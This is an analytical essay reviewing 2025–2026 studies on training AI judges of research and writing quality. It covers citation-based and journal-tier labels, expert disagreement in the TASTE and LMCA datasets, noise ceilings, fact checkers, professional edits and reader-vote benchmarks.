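Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained judges on citation counts. They took 2.1 million papers from the preprint site arXiv, paired papers from the same subfield with similar dates, and treated the more-cited paper in each pair as the preferred one. They kept a pair only if the gap was at least eight citations and at least 30% of the higher count. A pair with 20 and 12 citations qualifies, but one with 100 and 80 doesn't. This produced 720,341 training pairs.

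The judge reads the titles, abstracts and dates of both papers, reasons in writing, and picks the one it predicts will have more citations. It is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows the accuracy of the best judge, which has 30 billion parameters. As before, a pair counts as correct only if the judge picks the right paper in both orders.

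| What the judge had to predict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention in news and social media | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test, and a much smaller model can match that after training. The reviewer test was easier than it may seem because it compared papers that reviewers rated near the top with papers they rated near the bottom.

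A paper can gather citations for reasons unrelated to its quality, and Tong and colleagues tested several of these.

| Possible reason for more citations | Control | What the control leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The paper is older | Paired papers have similar dates | Very little |
| The author or institution is well known | 541 pairs in which both papers are linked to the same computer scientist | Different co-authors or publicity |
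| The topic is popular | 245 pairs with similar titles and abstracts | Fashions within a topic |
| The judge remembers the paper from its original training | 194 pairs published after the model's release | Very little |
| The claim is exciting but false | None | Everything |

In the author and topic tests, training still improved the two Qwen3 judges by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points, so the judges must have learned something beyond who is famous and which broad topics are popular. But these tests still use citation count as the label, so they can't show that the judges learned to recognize quality.

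### Training an idea generator with the judge

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller, 4-billion-parameter version of the judge to train a model that proposes research ideas. This model reads a highly cited paper and writes several follow-up ideas. The judge compares every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. With eight ideas, for example, an idea that beats five of the other seven earns 5/7, or about 0.71.

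Three large language models then compared ideas from the trained and untrained generators, and chose the trained generator's idea for 81.5% of the source papers. The figure was 73.0% when an untrained judge supplied the reward, so much of the gain didn't depend on learning from citations. Nobody carried out any of the ideas. The three models were predicting which idea would have more citations, so the result shows that the generator learned to write ideas that other models predict will be popular.

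### Publication records in the social sciences

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations take years to accumulate and depend on an author's network and a journal's prestige. They instead labelled each article with its journal's tier, after experts sorted the journals in eight fields into four tiers. A language model summarised each article as a short research pitch without the results, authors or journal. Gong and colleagues then trained models to predict the tier from the pitch, using about 2,100 to 5,600 pitches per field.

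The best trained model in each field was right between 55.0% of the time, in public administration, and 85.5%, in psychology, compared with 25% for guessing. In management, the best model scored 59.2%. A majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members scored 41.6%, excluding pitches with tied votes, and 11 leading general-purpose models averaged 31.1%. The trained models' confidence also gave some indication of whether they were right. On the 10% of pitches where they were most confident, their accuracy averaged 94.6% across the eight fields.

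This doesn't mean the model judges research better than the editors do. The label is where the article appeared, which also depends on how well the authors carried out the study and which reviewers they got. The model learned from thousands of examples of that label, while the editors had only the pitch and their own standards.

The model may also have learned to recognise journals. The bottom tier can include journals from neighbouring subjects, such as tourism journals in the sociology set, so the topic alone may reveal the tier of some articles. Gong and colleagues reply that if surface clues were enough, untrained models would do better than chance, but a model would learn which topics go with which tier during training. When the researchers mentioned journal lists in the instructions to general-purpose models, the models often tried to match the pitch to a journal by style and topic,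 so they left that version out of their main comparison.

Two further tests gave mixed results. Cutting the pitches to two or three sentences lowered a large trained model's score only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but lowered a small one's from 57.5% to 33.3%. Models trained on management and tested on the other seven fields averaged between 32.4% and 37.9%, not far above guessing. Most of what they learned seems specific to management, whether to its standards or to its journals.

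### Whether good reception means good work

Some evidence suggests that citations reflect quality. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) compares authors' rankings of their own submissions with later citations. Papers that authors ranked high averaged about 20 citations, twice as many as those they ranked low, and the gap held among both accepted and rejected papers. Fame is unlikely to explain the gap, since each author ranked only their own papers. But authors may have promoted their favourites more, or ranked papers by how popular they expected them to be.

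Fashion also affects citations. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) reports that research using AI has a larger share of highly cited papers than other research in nearly every field, and that this visibility doesn't fully explain its retractions. The citation-trained judge's success at predicting media attention is another reason for caution, because a judge of quality alone shouldn't predict online attention so well.

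A paper can score well on both citation count and journal rank and still be wrong. In 1998 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published a paper that linked a childhood vaccine to autism, and retracted it in 2010. Other researchers have cited the paper more than a thousand times, often to criticise it, but a citation count doesn't distinguish criticism from praise. The journal's rank would also have put the paper in the top tier.

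Combining several measures of reception doesn't solve this. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, offer a "gold-standard" score for papers in six fields. They weighted the score's features by how well each predicted citations or journal impact. Citations make up 29.5% of the score, the journal's impact 15.3%, and the number of authors and countries involved 10.1%, but no part of it measures whether a paper's claims are true.

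Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, don't use a paper's reception to judge research. They show a model the results of a recent project and ask it to choose between the next step the project's authors recommended and a plausible alternative from a similar paper. Eight models chose the authors' step, whichever option was shown first, for 45.0% to 67.5% of the 80 pairs. Trehan and Chopra don't treat the authors' choice as correct, so a disagreement isn't necessarily an error. The method is therefore useful for studying what models prefer, but it doesn't provide error labels.

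### Ideas that nobody tried

All these labels come from ideas that someone chose to pursue. Papers with Code listed published methods, and the journal records contain no rejected manuscripts. Even TasteVal's prediction test leaves out experiments that failed to run.

Records of past research can badly mislead a judge trained on them, because researchers choose which ideas to try. Suppose that 5% of unusual ideas would work, and researchers try one only after a promising pilot study. Out of 1,000 unusual ideas, they try 60, and 30 succeed. They try conventional ideas routinely, and 30% succeed. A judge trained on these records learns that unusual ideas work 50% of the time and conventional ones 30%. If a language model then produces hundreds of unusual ideas with no pilot studies behind them, the judge will favor them over conventional ideas, even though they are much more likely to fail.

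To correct this, a developer would have to test some ideas chosen at random, including ones that the judge rejects. AI agents make this cheaper in fields where experiments run on a computer. A full TasteVal attempt with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with about $9,100 for an expert. Testing randomly chosen ideas remains impractical when each test requires a clinical trial or a ten-year research programme.

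### Weak ideas and false claims

A judge trained on experimental results can flag ideas that are likely to perform poorly, at least on benchmarks like those in its training data, while one trained on reception can flag ideas that the field is likely to ignore. Either could help a laboratory that has hundreds of AI-generated proposals and can test only ten. The judge trained on reception will also flag some good ideas, because some influential papers get few citations at first, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge.

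Neither judge is suited to catching a false claim that people liked. The reception judges read an abstract or a pitch, not the evidence, and their training rewards them for rating a popular false paper highly. Suppose a field has equal numbers of striking and modest papers. Of the striking papers, 30% are wrong and 70% become highly cited. Of the modest papers, 10% are wrong and 30% become highly cited. A judge that relies only on these citation rates will rate the modest papers as more suspect, although the striking ones are wrong three times as often. Its AUROC for detecting errors is 0.34, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

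## Experts who disagree

Experts can read the work itself, so they can catch false claims that a citation count would not reveal. A developer can have experts score essays or research plans, then train a detector to predict the scores. But two competent experts often score the same work differently, and how the developer should handle the disagreement depends on its cause.

### Slips, standards and disputes

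Suppose two experts disagree about a research plan. One may have overlooked the sentence that describes the control group, a slip that a second reading would fix. Or both may have read carefully but applied different standards, with one favouring important questions and the other projects that a small team can finish. Or they may dispute a fact, such as whether a technique that works on small models will also work on large ones.

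Of the reasons experts disagree, only slips are random noise, which a majority vote can reduce. If each expert independently misreads 10% of plans, the majority of a three-expert panel is wrong on 2.8% of them, and a larger panel is wrong less often.

Adding experts to a panel doesn't settle a disagreement about standards. If 60% of a field puts importance first, more raters only measure that share more precisely, and a panel from another field might produce the opposite label. Standards for judging arguments vary a lot. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) lists datasets of arguments rated for clarity, civility, relevance or effectiveness, and an argument can do well on one of these and badly on another.

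A factual dispute has a right answer, but most experts may not know it. If 80% of experts wrongly expect a technique to work, a larger panel is more likely to choose the wrong label, and weighting experts by how often they agree with each other makes this worse.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) give some evidence of how common each cause is. They recorded AI safety researchers discussing research proposals that the researchers had scored differently. Claude Fable 5 summarised 129 disagreements and sorted them by main cause. The last column is my own grouping.

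| Main cause | Share | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Slip |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Slip |
| One didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% | Missing knowledge |
| They weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently | 21% | Standards |
| It was unclear how far a proposal had to answer the question set | 5% | Standards |
| They had different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% | Factual dispute |
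| Other | 19% | Unclear |

Slips account for less than a quarter of the disagreements. Slips and missing knowledge together account for only about a third, which is the share that more careful reading and research would resolve.

### How TASTE collected its labels

TASTE tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Baig and colleagues started with 93 human-written proposals from a four-month research fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote questions that might have prompted these proposals, and the team added some of its own. Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 short proposals for each question. Several rounds of selection, mostly by models, left 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions.

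Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals:

1. Four researchers independently scored the three proposals for a question from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.
2. The four split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements.
3. Each researcher revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair, who hadn't taken part in the discussion. The partners therefore couldn't raise this agreement rate merely by persuading each other. Random guessing would produce a match 50% of the time.

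| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

The rise from 53% to 68% required both discussion and filtering for strong confidence. Discussion alone didn't help. Averaging the confident researchers' original scores with their partners' scores gave 57%, so the discussion seems to have added something beyond averaging. But the 68% comes from only 58 comparisons, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from the mid-50s to about 80%.

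Without these steps, a comparison can look informative when it isn't. In a separate exercise, researchers preferred model-written proposals to paraphrased human ones about half the time. The researchers also agreed with each other only about half the time, so the even split doesn't show that the proposals were equally good. Baig and colleagues attribute it mostly to noise.

The benchmark keeps only strong-confidence preferences where the researcher's two scores differed by at least two points. Among proposals for the same question, this raised agreement to 83% but left only 18 comparisons, so the benchmark also includes pairs of proposals written for different questions. Often nobody else had scored both proposals in such a pair, so the comparison used one score for each proposal, drawn from researchers outside the original discussion.

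This produced 166 pairs, and one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Limiting each proposal to ten appearances left 92 pairs, with an estimated human agreement of 77%. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Removing different pairs to meet the limit gave estimates from 70% to 82%.

The filters favored certain researchers as well as certain proposals. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, and the top three together supplied 79, because the others rarely reported strong confidence or gave scores far enough apart to pass.

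### How models scored on TASTE

The 19 models' scores ranged from 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Fable 5. Extra reasoning seems to have helped Fable 5, which scored only 48% when set to reason briefly, but it didn't reliably help other models.

On the 74 pairs of proposals written for different questions, Fable 5 scored 69% when it could see the questions. On the 18 pairs written for the same question, it scored 31%, which rose to 47% when the researchers hid the question. Models applied a different standard from the researchers, tending to choose the proposal that answered the question more directly despite instructions not to focus on this.

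The sample is small, so each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, and the pairs aren't fully independent because they reuse 50 proposals. If 19 models had guessed independently, there would have been a 40 to 50% chance that at least one scored about 60%. Wording also matters, since Claude Opus 5 scored 51% when it had to predict a particular researcher's choice but 62% when asked for its own. The newest model tested came out in July 2026, so the results leave out later ones such as Opus 5.5, which did well at choosing experiments in TasteVal.

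A reader in the online discussion of *TASTE* called the comparison unfair because the researchers discussed their judgements and the models didn't. One of its authors replied that a reasoning model should benefit more from extra thinking time than from a staged discussion, but accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another reader calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. I agree with both objections. A researcher may notice a vague plan in ten minutes, but can rarely work out in that time whether an experiment would succeed.

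### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

More time doesn't settle some disputes between experts. Philosophers, for example, have argued for centuries about whether morality depends only on consequences. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, avoid this problem by asking experts to rate individual arguments instead of conclusions. Each item in their dataset, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), pairs a short text defending a position with a critique of it, and experts rate the critique.

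For example, one objection to utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being, is that it gives strange results when the amount of well-being is infinite. Supporters and opponents of utilitarianism can agree that this is a reasonable objection to a general defence of the view, and that it is nearly irrelevant to a defence limited to finite cases.

Some critiques are plainly wrong. One position text presents an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique of this argument is that the first premise already contains a moral claim. That premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, so three experts gave the critique overall scores between 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A critique that identified the moral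 claim in the second premise scored between 0.95 and 1.

The experts give seven scores from 0 to 1, including centrality (how much the position depends on the claims under attack), strength (how well the critique refutes those claims) and an overall score. Experts who differ on centrality and strength can still agree on their product, which measures how far the critique refutes the whole position. For a critique of approval voting, in which people can vote for several candidates, one expert gave 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while another gave 0.34 and 0.94. The products are 0.34 and 0.32. The two experts had described the critique's target differently but agreed about how much it damaged the position. Cooper and colleagues therefore use only the product when they score models.

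To test the ratings, four to six experts independently rated 52 critiques, then spent seven to eight hours discussing them. They were told to change a rating only in response to arguments, not just because others disagreed. The table shows how far each set of ratings was from the experts' final average, measured on a weighted mix of the scores.

| Ratings | Average distance from the final average |
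|---|---|
| Individual experts, before discussion | 0.08 to 0.13 |
| Individual experts, after discussion | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| GPT-5 | 0.17 |

The comparison somewhat favours the experts, because the average includes each expert's own final ratings. Still, all but three of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. In one case, experts who held opposite views about a critique's conclusion came to agree closely about its strength.

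The three remaining cases show the limits of the method. In one, the experts couldn't agree on what the text meant. In another, they disagreed about whether the position already accounted for the critique's point. The third involved a critique that appeals to intuition, and rating such an argument comes close to rating its conclusion. The critique was that someone born without legs and someone whose government removed their legs at birth are equally unfree. Four experts gave it overall ratings of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78.

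### Labels that come mostly from one person

By August 2026, LMCA contained 2,140 ratings of 1,461 arguments, so at least 782 arguments had only one rating. Emery Cooper, one of its creators, had rated all but 16 of the arguments.

Using one main rater keeps the standards fairly consistent, but a detector trained on LMCA learns Cooper's standards and opinions along with whatever makes an argument good. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) tests models on LMCA by how closely they match one reference rater's scores. If that rater consistently undervalues some kind of argument, a model that does the same will get a better score.

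Slips are easier to fix. On the 52 test critiques, Cooper's first ratings were 0.123 from the experts' final average. Before the group discussion, Cooper rechecked most of these ratings with the help of model-written judgements, and the distance fell to 0.077. Most of the improvement seemed to come from the rechecking, and little from the models. A developer with one good expert might therefore gain a lot by paying that expert to recheck their ratings.

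A detector could also score well on this dataset by recognising who wrote a critique, without judging its quality. Critiques written by models are disproportionately weak, and long ones written by the researchers are nearly always strong. Some detectors in earlier experiments took a similar shortcut by recognising the traces of planted errors.

The Conceptual Reasoning Index is weighted 60% to LMCA, 20% to the consistency benchmark ACCoRD, and 20% to DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory. Cooper and colleagues estimate that a perfect judge would score about 85 on LMCA, because the human ratings are noisy, and about 100 on the other two. The ceiling for the index is therefore 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100, or about 91. Opus 5 had the highest index score on 10 August 2026, at 73.6. Opus 5 was near chance in TASTE's main test, so judging arguments and judging research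 proposals may be different skills, although TASTE is too small to be sure.

### How high a perfect judge could score

According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, an LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. The ceiling of 85 therefore means a correlation of 0.85, not 85% agreement. In the simplest model, each expert's rating is the true quality plus independent noise. A perfect judge then agrees with an expert more than two experts agree with each other, because only one side of the comparison is noisy. If two experts' ratings have a correlation of r, a perfect judge's correlation with one expert is √r, so a ceiling of 0.85 would correspond to a correlation between experts of about 0.72.

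The same applies to TASTE's 77%, which is the estimated agreement between researchers and isn't the highest score that a judge could reach. Suppose each pair of proposals has a hidden consensus answer, and each researcher independently matches it with probability a. Two researchers agree when both match it or both miss it:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.77.

This gives (2a − 1)² = 0.54, so a is about 0.87. A judge that always gave the consensus label would therefore match a researcher's label about 87% of the time, which is the noise ceiling.

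The calculation assumes that every pair is equally hard, which is unlikely. Suppose instead that researchers always agree on 54% of the pairs and are evenly split on the rest. Two of them will still agree 77% of the time, because they agree by chance on half of the other 46%. A perfect judge would also score 77%, because it can do no better than chance at matching a researcher's answer on the evenly split pairs. For interchangeable researchers, the ceiling can be anywhere between 77% and the calculated figure, depending on how much the pairs differ in difficulty.

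TASTE's researchers aren't interchangeable. Each label comes from someone who was strongly confident after a discussion and saw a large gap in quality. The researchers who checked the labels could have any confidence level, and often a different person scored each proposal. If the checkers match the consensus only 80% of the time, the labels must match it 95% of the time to produce 77% agreement, and the ceiling would be 95%.

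The researchers' mistakes may not be independent, because all ten came from two organisations in the same research community and may share opinions that other experts would reject. The ceiling applies to a judge that predicts this group's consensus, and a judge that correctly predicted which projects would succeed might score lower. A model could also exceed the ceiling by learning the habits of the researcher who supplied each label.

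### Three ways to train on disagreement

When experts disagree, a developer can train the detector on the majority verdict, keep only the cases where most experts agree, or train the detector to predict the distribution of ratings. Suppose ten experts read each of four passages, and the developer counts a passage as agreed if at least eight give the same verdict.

| Passage | Experts who flag it | Majority label | Label if only agreed cases are kept | Distribution label |
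|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an obvious error | 9 | Wrong | Wrong | 0.9 |
| Wrong by one common standard but not another | 6 | Wrong | Left out | 0.6 |
| Contains an error that only specialists notice | 2 | Right | Right | 0.2 |
| Sound | 0 | Right | Right | 0.0 |

Labeling each passage by majority vote removes experts' independent slips and gives the detector a clear target, but it hides disagreement. If 60% of experts would flag a passage, a panel of five will flag it by majority vote 68% of the time, and a panel of 101 will flag it 98% of the time. With a large panel, the detector learns to flag the passage with near certainty, even though 40% of experts would not flag it.

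Keeping only the cases experts agree on gives cleaner labels, and the detector learns to recognise clear errors and clearly sound work. But it isn't trained on contested passages, so nothing discourages it from being confident about them. The filter also doesn't remove the specialist error in the third row. Eight of the ten experts agree that the passage is fine, so it stays in the data with the wrong label.

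A detector trained on distribution labels learns what share of experts would flag a passage. Its score can show that a passage is contested, and even a score of 0.2 reflects the specialists' objection, if only weakly. The developer can train on one randomly chosen expert's verdict per passage instead of collecting ten. With the usual penalty, this leads to the same share on average, though it takes more passages.

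The share of experts who object is still a proxy label. A score of 0.5 doesn't show whether experts made slips, applied different standards or disagreed about the facts. The developer can find out some of this by recording who gave each rating and why. If the same people always object to the same kind of passage, they are probably applying different standards, not making slips.

A detector trained to predict each expert separately can learn to predict ratings without judging whether a proposal is good. When TASTE's models were given examples of the researchers' past ratings, they often relied on crude rules about which techniques a researcher liked. One such rule was that a researcher gave mostly 3s and marked down ideas that relied on synthetic data.

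Neither TASTE nor LMCA compared detectors trained on each of the three kinds of label, so we don't know how large these effects are in practice.

### Whether filtering removes the cases that matter

One objection to filtering is that it discards the hardest cases, where a developer most needs help. After discussion, TASTE had about 8,500 comparisons between proposals for different questions in which both sides had a preference. Only 135 of them passed its filters for strong confidence and a gap of at least two points. A model could do well on those 135 and still be useless for choosing between two plausible projects.

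Baig and colleagues focus on cases where experts agree because the right answer is otherwise unclear. On most of the pairs they left out, researchers outside the discussion agreed with the label about half the time. Including those pairs would have made the benchmark larger, but a perfect judge would have scored little better than a bad one on them. Some of the pairs were disputed only because somebody had misread a proposal.

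I find this convincing for a test but less so for training. A detector that has seen only clear cases may be as confident about a value judgement as about arithmetic, which is the fault Canavan and colleagues found in label-free methods. Developers could test accuracy on the agreed cases and still train on the contested ones, using the spread of ratings as the label. They could also spend more time resolving disagreements before discarding any cases, as the LMCA team did. But that team needed seven to eight hours of meetings for 52 critiques, so this is practical only for a small part of a training set.

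## Long-form writing

A checker can test a factual claim in a ten-page report, such as a date, by comparing it with other sources. But nobody can find a weak argument by checking one sentence at a time, because the weakness depends on how the pages fit together. The same is true of faults in structure and style, so developers need labels for these faults that don't come from checking individual claims.

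### Checking one claim at a time

A claim checker splits a text into claims, searches for evidence on each, and decides whether the evidence supports it. Each claim has something close to an answer key, though finding it can take hours. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check AI-written research reports on questions from their own fields. Among the claims to be checked, the researchers hid some that they already knew to be right or wrong, with four planted errors for every correct claim. The specialists labelled only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

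Specialists did much better when models challenged their labels. A checking agent that disagreed with a label had to submit evidence, and the specialist decided whether to change the label. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims was 90.9%. The strongest agent reads the whole report for context, searches for documents and asks follow-up questions about each one. On the benchmark that came out of this process, it was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE, an older checker that relies on short search extracts. Agents proposed some of the benchmark's labels, so the benchmark may favour them.

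A checker's flags can be much less reliable than its approvals. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) evaluated the checker VeriScore on claims where two human annotators agreed. VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it flagged.

### True claims that mislead

A text can pass all of these checks and still be badly wrong. Suppose a summary of a drug trial correctly reports that the drug reduced heart attacks, but leaves out that patients who took it were more likely to die. *Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes to catch such omissions by listing facts from source material, weighting them by importance, and measuring how many the text covers. An original essay may have no source to draw on, so somebody has to decide what a complete answer would contain.

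The order of true claims can mislead too. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) took summaries of books and television episodes and had a model retell the events in a different order, as if each followed from the last. In one example, Mike is violent, he and Amy break up, and she later goes out with John. In the reordered version, her outing with John seems to provoke the violence.

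FActScore breaks a text into small facts and checks each one. Its AUROC for telling these stories from accurate ones was 0.50, the same as guessing. GPT-4o-mini, the model FActScore used, reached 0.64 when it read the whole text at once. Newer models would probably do better at reading the whole text, but a stronger model wouldn't help FActScore, because reordering the events leaves the small facts unchanged. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) makes the same objection to any flat list of yes-or-no fact checks, which can't represent order or grouping.

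### Labels from professional edits

Ordinary editing produces labels for faults of style. When an editor rewrites a sentence, the change marks where the fault was and implies that the new version is better. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained judges on 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited, with about eight changes to each. Each paragraph also has quality scores from 1 to 10 for the versions before and after editing.

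They made two kinds of training examples from each pair. In one, the judge was given both versions and had to pick the edited one, with every pair shown in both orders. In the other, it was given a single version and had to predict its score. A thousand pairs gave 4,000 examples. They also trained a separate model on the edits to mark weak phrases and rewrite them.

Nine professional writers then ranked drafts and revisions that the judge had scored. The judge agreed with their preferences 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when its two scores differed by more than a point. When the scores were within half a point, an individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time. The judge's verdict is therefore more trustworthy when the gap between its scores is larger.

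The judge also did well on a benchmark made from five existing sets of comparisons. Part of its success may come from recognising AI writing, since the worse version in each of its training pairs was the unedited AI text. The table compares the judge with OpenAI's o3, the best untrained language model in the test, and with Pangram, a program that only estimates whether AI wrote a text.

| Texts compared | Trained judge | o3 | Pangram |
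|---|---|---|---|
| Human and AI paragraphs | 99.8% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Longer texts, human and AI | 80.6% | 85.4% | 72.6% |
| AI paragraphs, some with professional edits | 72.6% | 41.4% | 56.5% |
| Two human writers | 67.3% | 67.5% | 47.3% |
| Two AI responses, labelled by crowd votes | 51.0% | 59.6% | 48.4% |
| Average | 74.3% | 64.3% | 65.0% |

Pangram doesn't assess quality, yet its average is slightly higher than o3's. Without the first row, the trained judge's lead over o3 shrinks from ten points to about four. The judge did learn something besides how to spot AI text, since it scored well above chance when both writers were human. But o3 did equally well there without training on edits.

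Edits are also a poor source of labels for structural faults. These paragraphs were 150 to 400 words long. An editor who thinks an essay's whole argument fails can't show this by changing a phrase, and a detector trained on the edits would treat every sentence the editor left alone as sound.

### Reader votes

Professional edits are expensive, but websites collect readers' votes for free. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used stories from a Reddit forum where people write in response to a shared prompt and readers upvote the stories they like.

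A raw vote count reflects much more than a story's quality. Older stories have had longer to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues kept a pair only if the more popular story was also the newer one. They also dropped stories with fewer than ten votes and pairs with close vote counts. The longer story had more votes in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

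The best trained judges picked the more popular story 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the best untrained model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Filtering mattered more than the amount of data. A small model trained on about 395,000 pairs that were not controlled for time and length levelled off at 65%, below the same model trained on the filtered pairs. But the test pairs had gone through the same filters, which gives the filtered training data some advantage.

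No filter of this kind removes the voters' tastes. Fein and colleagues cite reports that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and they noticed that winning stories often had a twist or a joke. They also used their judge to rank 64 new AI-written stories for each of 40 prompts, then had crowd-workers compare the highest-ranked story with the lowest-ranked. The crowd-workers chose the highest-ranked story 57% of the time and the lowest-ranked 41% of the time. That margin is small, since the best and worst of 64 stories should be the easiest to tell apart.

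### Preferences when neither text has obvious mistakes

A judge can do well on many preference tests by spotting the text with factual errors or bad grammar. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to remove these cues. Their WritingPreferenceBench contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts by language models, from poems to product reviews. They screened out texts with factual errors, serious grammatical mistakes or clear departures from the prompt, and pairs with large differences in length. Trained annotators scored each text for creative quality on a four-point scale. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least a point.

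Reward models that output only a score averaged 52.7%, close to guessing. On RewardBench's objective tasks, which include spotting safety problems and factual errors, reward models reach about 95%. They seem to have learned little beyond finding mistakes, so a high score from such a model is some evidence that an essay has no factual errors but very little evidence that the essay is good.

These numbers make the size of the drop look more certain than it is. One of the four score-only models was built to judge mathematics, and its English results are identical to another model's in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The preferred English texts were also still longer than the others, averaging 1,450 words against 840, although the medians were closer, at 962 and 792.

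Reward models that reason in writing before deciding did better, mostly because one of the three scored 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. The other two scored between 50% and 63%. Fourteen general-purpose models without special training averaged 53.9%, and those designed to reason did no better than the rest. In LitBench, training a judge to reason in writing lowered its accuracy to 72%. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning judge partly on more than 4,000 pairs labelled by professional screenwriters, and it agreed with screenwriters on 68% of 500 test pairs. Written reasoning may help with the right training, but these results don't show that it usually does.

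### Whose preference becomes the label

The judge trained on professional edits scored only 51% on crowd votes, so professionals and crowd voters may want different things. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared similar groups directly. Three AI models and writers from leading American creative writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of famous authors. The readers were 28 of these writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public. They saw one human and one AI passage, without being told which was which, and chose the better written.

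Researchers often report agreement between readers as κ (kappa), which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. The similarity measure that Goel and colleagues used for models has the same form. κ is 1 if readers always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. When readers judged the quality of passages by AI models given only instructions and examples, κ was 0.41 for the trained readers and 0.08 for the general readers. If readers choose each option half the time overall, chance agreement is 50%, so two readers agree on about 70% of pairs when κ is 0.41 and 54% when it is 0.08.

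The two groups also leaned in opposite directions. The odds ratios in the study correspond to the following rates.

| Readers | Chose the AI passage, model given instructions and examples | Chose the AI passage, model trained on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in writing | 27% | 58% |
| General | 57% | 70% |

Going by the first column, a detector trained on the writers' choices would learn that the AI prose is worse than the human prose, while one trained on the general readers' choices would learn the opposite. Adding readers to either group wouldn't resolve this disagreement, as with experts who apply different standards.

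The trained readers' higher agreement raises the noise ceiling, but it may partly reflect tastes learned from similar training. They also disliked passages that read like AI writing. Pangram flagged 97% of the AI passages in the first condition but only 3% of those from models trained on an author's books. The trained readers mostly preferred the passages from those models to human work. A developer has to decide whom the writing is for before collecting labels, and a literary magazine and a general news site might reasonably choose different readers.

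### Rewarding a critic when the revision improves

A preference between two texts doesn't explain what is wrong with the worse one. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, train a critic to explain faults in a way that helps a writer fix them. Both the critic and the writer are language models with 8 billion parameters. Training works as follows:

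1. The writer produces a draft.
2. The critic writes four different critiques of it.
3. The writer revises the same draft four times, once with each critique.
4. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, reads the draft, the critique and the revision. It gives a score from 1 to 10 for whether the critique identified a real weakness, the writer followed it, and that aspect of the text improved.
5. Training makes the critic more likely to write critiques that score above the average of the four.

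Scoring the revision alone would reward a useless critique whenever the writer improved the draft without its help. To test for this, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues had the writer revise its answers to WritingBench, a set of writing tasks. Its score rose by 0.97 points with no critique, by 0.55 with a critique of some other text, and by 2.78 with the trained critic's critique of its own answer. The content of the critique therefore affects the quality of the revision, at least as scored by the model that grades WritingBench.

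They then trained the writer to prefer its improved revisions to its first drafts. In the last row of the table, training alternated between the critic and the writer for three rounds.

| Source of the critiques | WritingBench | Creative tasks in HelloBench | Key points covered in research reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original writer) | 72.3 | 39.1 | 71.9% |
| Untrained critic with 120 billion parameters | 75.4 | 50.9 | 73.5% |
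| Trained critic | 76.0 | 53.8 | 75.2% |
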